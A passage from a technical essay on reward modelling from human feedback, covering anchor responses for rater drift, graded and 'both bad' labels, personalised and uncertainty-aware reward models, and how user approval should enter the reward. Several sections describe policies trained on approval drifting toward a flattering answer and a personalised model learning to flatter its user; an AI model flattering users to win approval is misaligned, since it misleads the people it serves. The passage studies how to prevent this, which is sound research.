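Anchors make a change in the threshold look too small if raters remember and repeat their earlier verdicts. If half the raters recognise B and repeat their January verdict, its approval falls only to 28%, and the estimated rise in the threshold is 0.44 instead of 1. Longer gaps between ratings help. Giving each anchor to new, randomly chosen raters each time also helps, although it measures the average threshold and not any one person's. Rewording the anchor is riskier because the new wording can itself change people's judgements.

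Anchors can also mislead if preferences change. If B alone loses one unit of utility, its approval falls to 18% even though the threshold hasn't changed. The developer can detect this from the comparisons, because A now wins 88% of them. A change that affects both anchors equally is harder to detect. If bakers grow tired of long answers and A and B each lose one unit, every figure is the same as in the June column, and the developer would wrongly conclude that people had become stricter.

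A third anchor in a different style, such as a short list of tips D with a utility of 0.5, would separate the two explanations. If the threshold rises by 1, approval of D drops from 50% to 27%, and A still beats D 62% of the time. If bakers only like long answers less than before, approval of D stays at 50%, and A wins 38% of comparisons with D. Anchors should therefore cover several topics, styles and levels of quality.

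Image-quality researchers already use anchors to fix a zero point. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues give every undistorted image a quality of 0, which puts images of different scenes on one scale. Using anchors to track chatbot raters over months is an inference from that work. The anchors would measure only the paid raters' threshold, because ordinary users bring their own questions. To learn the users' threshold, a developer would have to survey a random sample of them.

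### Graded labels and "both bad"

A rater who compares two responses can also record how much better one is. The usual model applies cut-offs to the difference in utility, with more cut-offs when there are more options. With cut-offs at −0.5 and 0.5, for example, raters comparing the two bread answers would choose "A is better" 62% of the time, "about the same" 20% and "B is better" 18%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests a version that learns the cut-offs along with the scores, using human comparisons on a seven-level scale. Earlier methods set such numbers by hand. The version with symmetric cut-offs had the best average score in seven of the 12 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, and one of the hand-set methods did in four. In a separate test against a plain Bradley–Terry model, it made 35% fewer ranking errors (282 instead of 433).

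The researchers put more emphasis on the size of the errors. When the plain model ranked a pair wrongly, the two scores differed by 3.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for the new model, a reduction of 87%. But the two models' scores may not be on the same scale, and the new method penalises large cut-offs, which also tends to keep scores small. Dividing all the plain model's scores by eight would reduce the size of its errors by about as much without changing any rankings.

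They also moved up to 100% of the labels by one level, as might happen if raters' standards changed and they became more reluctant to say "much better". The average benchmark score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels, because the cut-offs moved to compensate. When they replaced labels at random instead, performance held up with 25% of the labels replaced and declined gradually beyond that.

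Grades also need a shared meaning. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. It proves that finer grades make a reward model less prone to fitting noise if the labels match the population's preferences on average. For the bread answers, a three-level label that meets this condition can have about a third of the variance of a yes-or-no one. However, raters have to guess what other people would choose. Finer grades also worked better in the paper's experiments, and including some ties helped. Developers often discard the extra detail in finer grades. For Llama 3, Meta collected four grades but merged the top two and discarded the rest.

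In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) avoid grades by asking which of two preferences is stronger. This improved the trained model's answers, but the labels came from dataset scores or a language model. A person would have to read four responses to give each label.

A "both bad" button instead records whether the answers meet the rater's threshold, which comparisons alone can't show. If raters can reject both bread answers, and the option to reject has a utility equal to the threshold, 31% will reject both at a threshold of 0.5 and 55% at a threshold of 1.5. Those who pick an answer choose A 73% of the time in both cases. The rejection rate therefore changes with the threshold while the preference for A over B stays the same, but raters make fewer choices between A and B. The button needs to be separate from "about the same", which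 could mean that both answers are excellent. Rho and Lee's simulation supports this design, but it doesn't show how people would use the button.

### Personal and group scores

Giving each rater their own threshold accounts for differences in strictness but not in taste. In the earlier example of experienced bakers and beginners, a single score places A 0.37 ahead of B, which is wrong for both groups. Separate scores for the two groups would fix this if the developer knew which group each rater belonged to.

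A common way to go further is to share most of the model between users. In the standard set-up that *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes, one network turns responses into features and each user has their own weights for those features. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports adapting a reward model to a target preference with around 50 examples. The developer can then use the adapted model to choose among several responses from a shared policy, instead of training a policy for each user. But at the click rate of the Google developers in Nam and colleagues' study, a user would need more than 8,000 turns to give 50 thumbs ratings. *PerSPL* (2026) addresses this shortage of feedback by guessing labels for responses that the user has not compared.

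Ma and colleagues call their method personalisation from binary feedback, but it involves no thumbs. Texts that the user wrote count as approvals, and texts by other people count as disapprovals. The trouble is that other people's texts also contain much that the user would like, such as correct facts and a suitable format. The researchers therefore estimate the overlap, α, and correct the loss for disapprovals:

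[loss on others' texts − α × loss on the user's own texts] / (1 − α)

Both losses treat the texts as disapprovals. Subtracting the second loss from the first removes the penalty for what the user has in common with everyone else. If the result is negative, the method replaces it with zero.

They tested this on five writing tasks and measured how many words the output shared with what the user had written. On all five, plain KTO and BCO did worse than training the model to imitate the user, while the corrected method did better. On product reviews, for example, the scores were 0.298 for KTO, 0.315 for BCO, 0.319 for imitation and 0.353 for the corrected method. This is good evidence that other people's data make poor negative labels without a correction. It is weaker evidence about chatbot feedback, because an answer can sound like the user without being useful to them. The method also needs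 access to other users' raw texts, which raises privacy problems.

Another drawback of personal scores is that a model learning one user's tastes can also learn to flatter that user, so the quality checks need to stay the same for everyone.

### Uncertainty and retraining

An ordinary reward model gives a single score without indicating how reliable it is. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) add an estimate of uncertainty after training. They measure how sharply the loss curves around the best values of the last layer's roughly 512 parameters. If the loss hardly changes when a parameter moves, the data leave its value uncertain. They then ask for comparisons involving strong or uncertain responses. An equal mix of the two worked best on a mathematical test problem, but their language-model test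 used a network of only 70 million parameters.

A developer could also subtract the uncertainty from the reward. Suppose the flattering answer C scores 1.2 with a standard error of 0.5, and A scores 1 with a standard error of 0.1. Subtracting one standard error puts A ahead, at 0.9 to 0.7. But this works only if flattery is rare in the data. If thousands of raters have approved of flattering answers, C's standard error will be small and its score will still be too high.

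A reward model can also use a separate precision for each rater. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) covers models that estimate rewards and raters' reliability together from comparisons, including one that allows for raters who tend to choose the option with the lower true score. This requires raters to judge enough of the same items to tell carelessness from a minority taste.

Frequent retraining keeps the model up to date, but leaves fewer labels for each version and gives the policy more chances to influence its own feedback. Developers may be able to use anchors to decide when to retrain. If approvals of the anchors shift but comparisons don't, the developer can update the thresholds without changing the utilities. If the comparisons shift too, the developer needs new data to update the utilities, perhaps giving the old data less weight. Cursor's releases every five hours show that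 rapid updating is possible, but not that it works better than a slower schedule.

### Where approval enters the reward

Even a well-corrected approval score can reward the wrong answers. Suppose careful comparisons recover the true utilities of the three bread answers, which are 1 for A, 0 for the vague B and 0.8 for the flattering C. Users' approvals give the same answers scores of 0, 1.5 and 1. The starting policy gives A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10%, and β is 0.1.

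| Use of the approval score | A | B | C | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add it to the quality score | 0% | 18% | 82% | 0.65 |
| Add it only if quality is at least 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Use it only for evaluation | 97% | 0% | 3% | 0.99 |

The minimum removes the vague answer but not the flattering one, which scores high enough to pass. Giving the approval score a lower weight would help more in this case. If the developer multiplied it by 0.1 before adding it, the policy would answer with A 92% of the time. Setting the minimum also requires some absolute labels.

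These numbers depend on the quality score being right. If users have discovered that A's advice doesn't work in their ovens, and approval is kept out of the reward, their feedback has no effect until someone reads the evaluation. Using approval only for evaluation carries some of the same risk, because a developer who always releases the version with the most thumbs-ups still selects for thumbs-ups, but more slowly than training on them would.

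*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) describes a middle course in which clicks, likes and dislikes from the past three months inform one of five reward dimensions. It first corrects this feedback for exposure, because popular categories such as smartphones collect far more of it than niche ones. Meta tested addition on real users by varying the weight on hearts. The case for using a minimum, or for using feedback only in evaluation, is inferred from failures like Meta's experiment and the GPT-4o update.

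### Matching remedies to problems

| Problem | Format it harms | Diagnostic | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Both | Ask the same raters again | More labels, or a flip-rate correction | Tested, mostly with simulated errors |
| Systematic error | Both | Check a random sample against facts or later results | A separate quality score, with little or no weight on approval | Partly tested on users, otherwise inferred |
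| Selection bias | Mainly approvals | Survey a random sample of users, including those who didn't click | Estimate click rates from the survey and reweight | Related corrections tested in simulation |
| Threshold drift | Approvals | Re-rate anchors singly and in pairs | A threshold that varies with time | Inferred |
| Preference change | Both | Repeat old comparisons in several styles | New labels, with less weight on old ones | Tested with simulated changes |

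The diagnostics matter because the remedies can conflict. Averaging more labels reduces random error, but if preferences have changed, it mixes old preferences with new ones. A time-varying threshold corrects for raters becoming stricter, but it can hide a real decline in the chatbot's quality if the developer has no anchors for comparison.

### Would a simple Bradley–Terry model do as well?

When errors are random and preferences are stable, a plain Bradley–Terry model with more comparisons is often as good as a more complex model, because comparisons remove the approval threshold and extra labels reduce the noise. A developer who has only comparisons, and only needs to rank answers to the same prompt, gains nothing from modelling thresholds.

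Sun and colleagues partly tested the objection. They trained Bradley–Terry models and classifiers that score one response at a time, then measured how well each picked the best of 500 responses. The labels came from existing reward models instead of human raters, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better above that. At a fixed level of noise, increasing the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 didn't eliminate the classifiers' lead, although the two kinds of model were equally simple.

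Both kinds of model also improved when Sun and colleagues paired responses to different prompts, especially where responses to the same prompt were too similar to be informative. Comparing responses to different prompts, such as advice about bread and a birthday poem, may be harder for people than for a reward model.

More labels from the same mix of raters and dates can't correct systematic error or preference change, however simple or elaborate the model.

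A developer can therefore begin with the plain model and add a part only when it improves predictions of labels held out of training, preferably the most recent ones. A good fit to the training data is not enough, because extra parameters can absorb real differences in quality. For example, if some raters approve fewer answers because they happened to receive the worst ones, a model with personal thresholds may attribute their low ratings to strictness.
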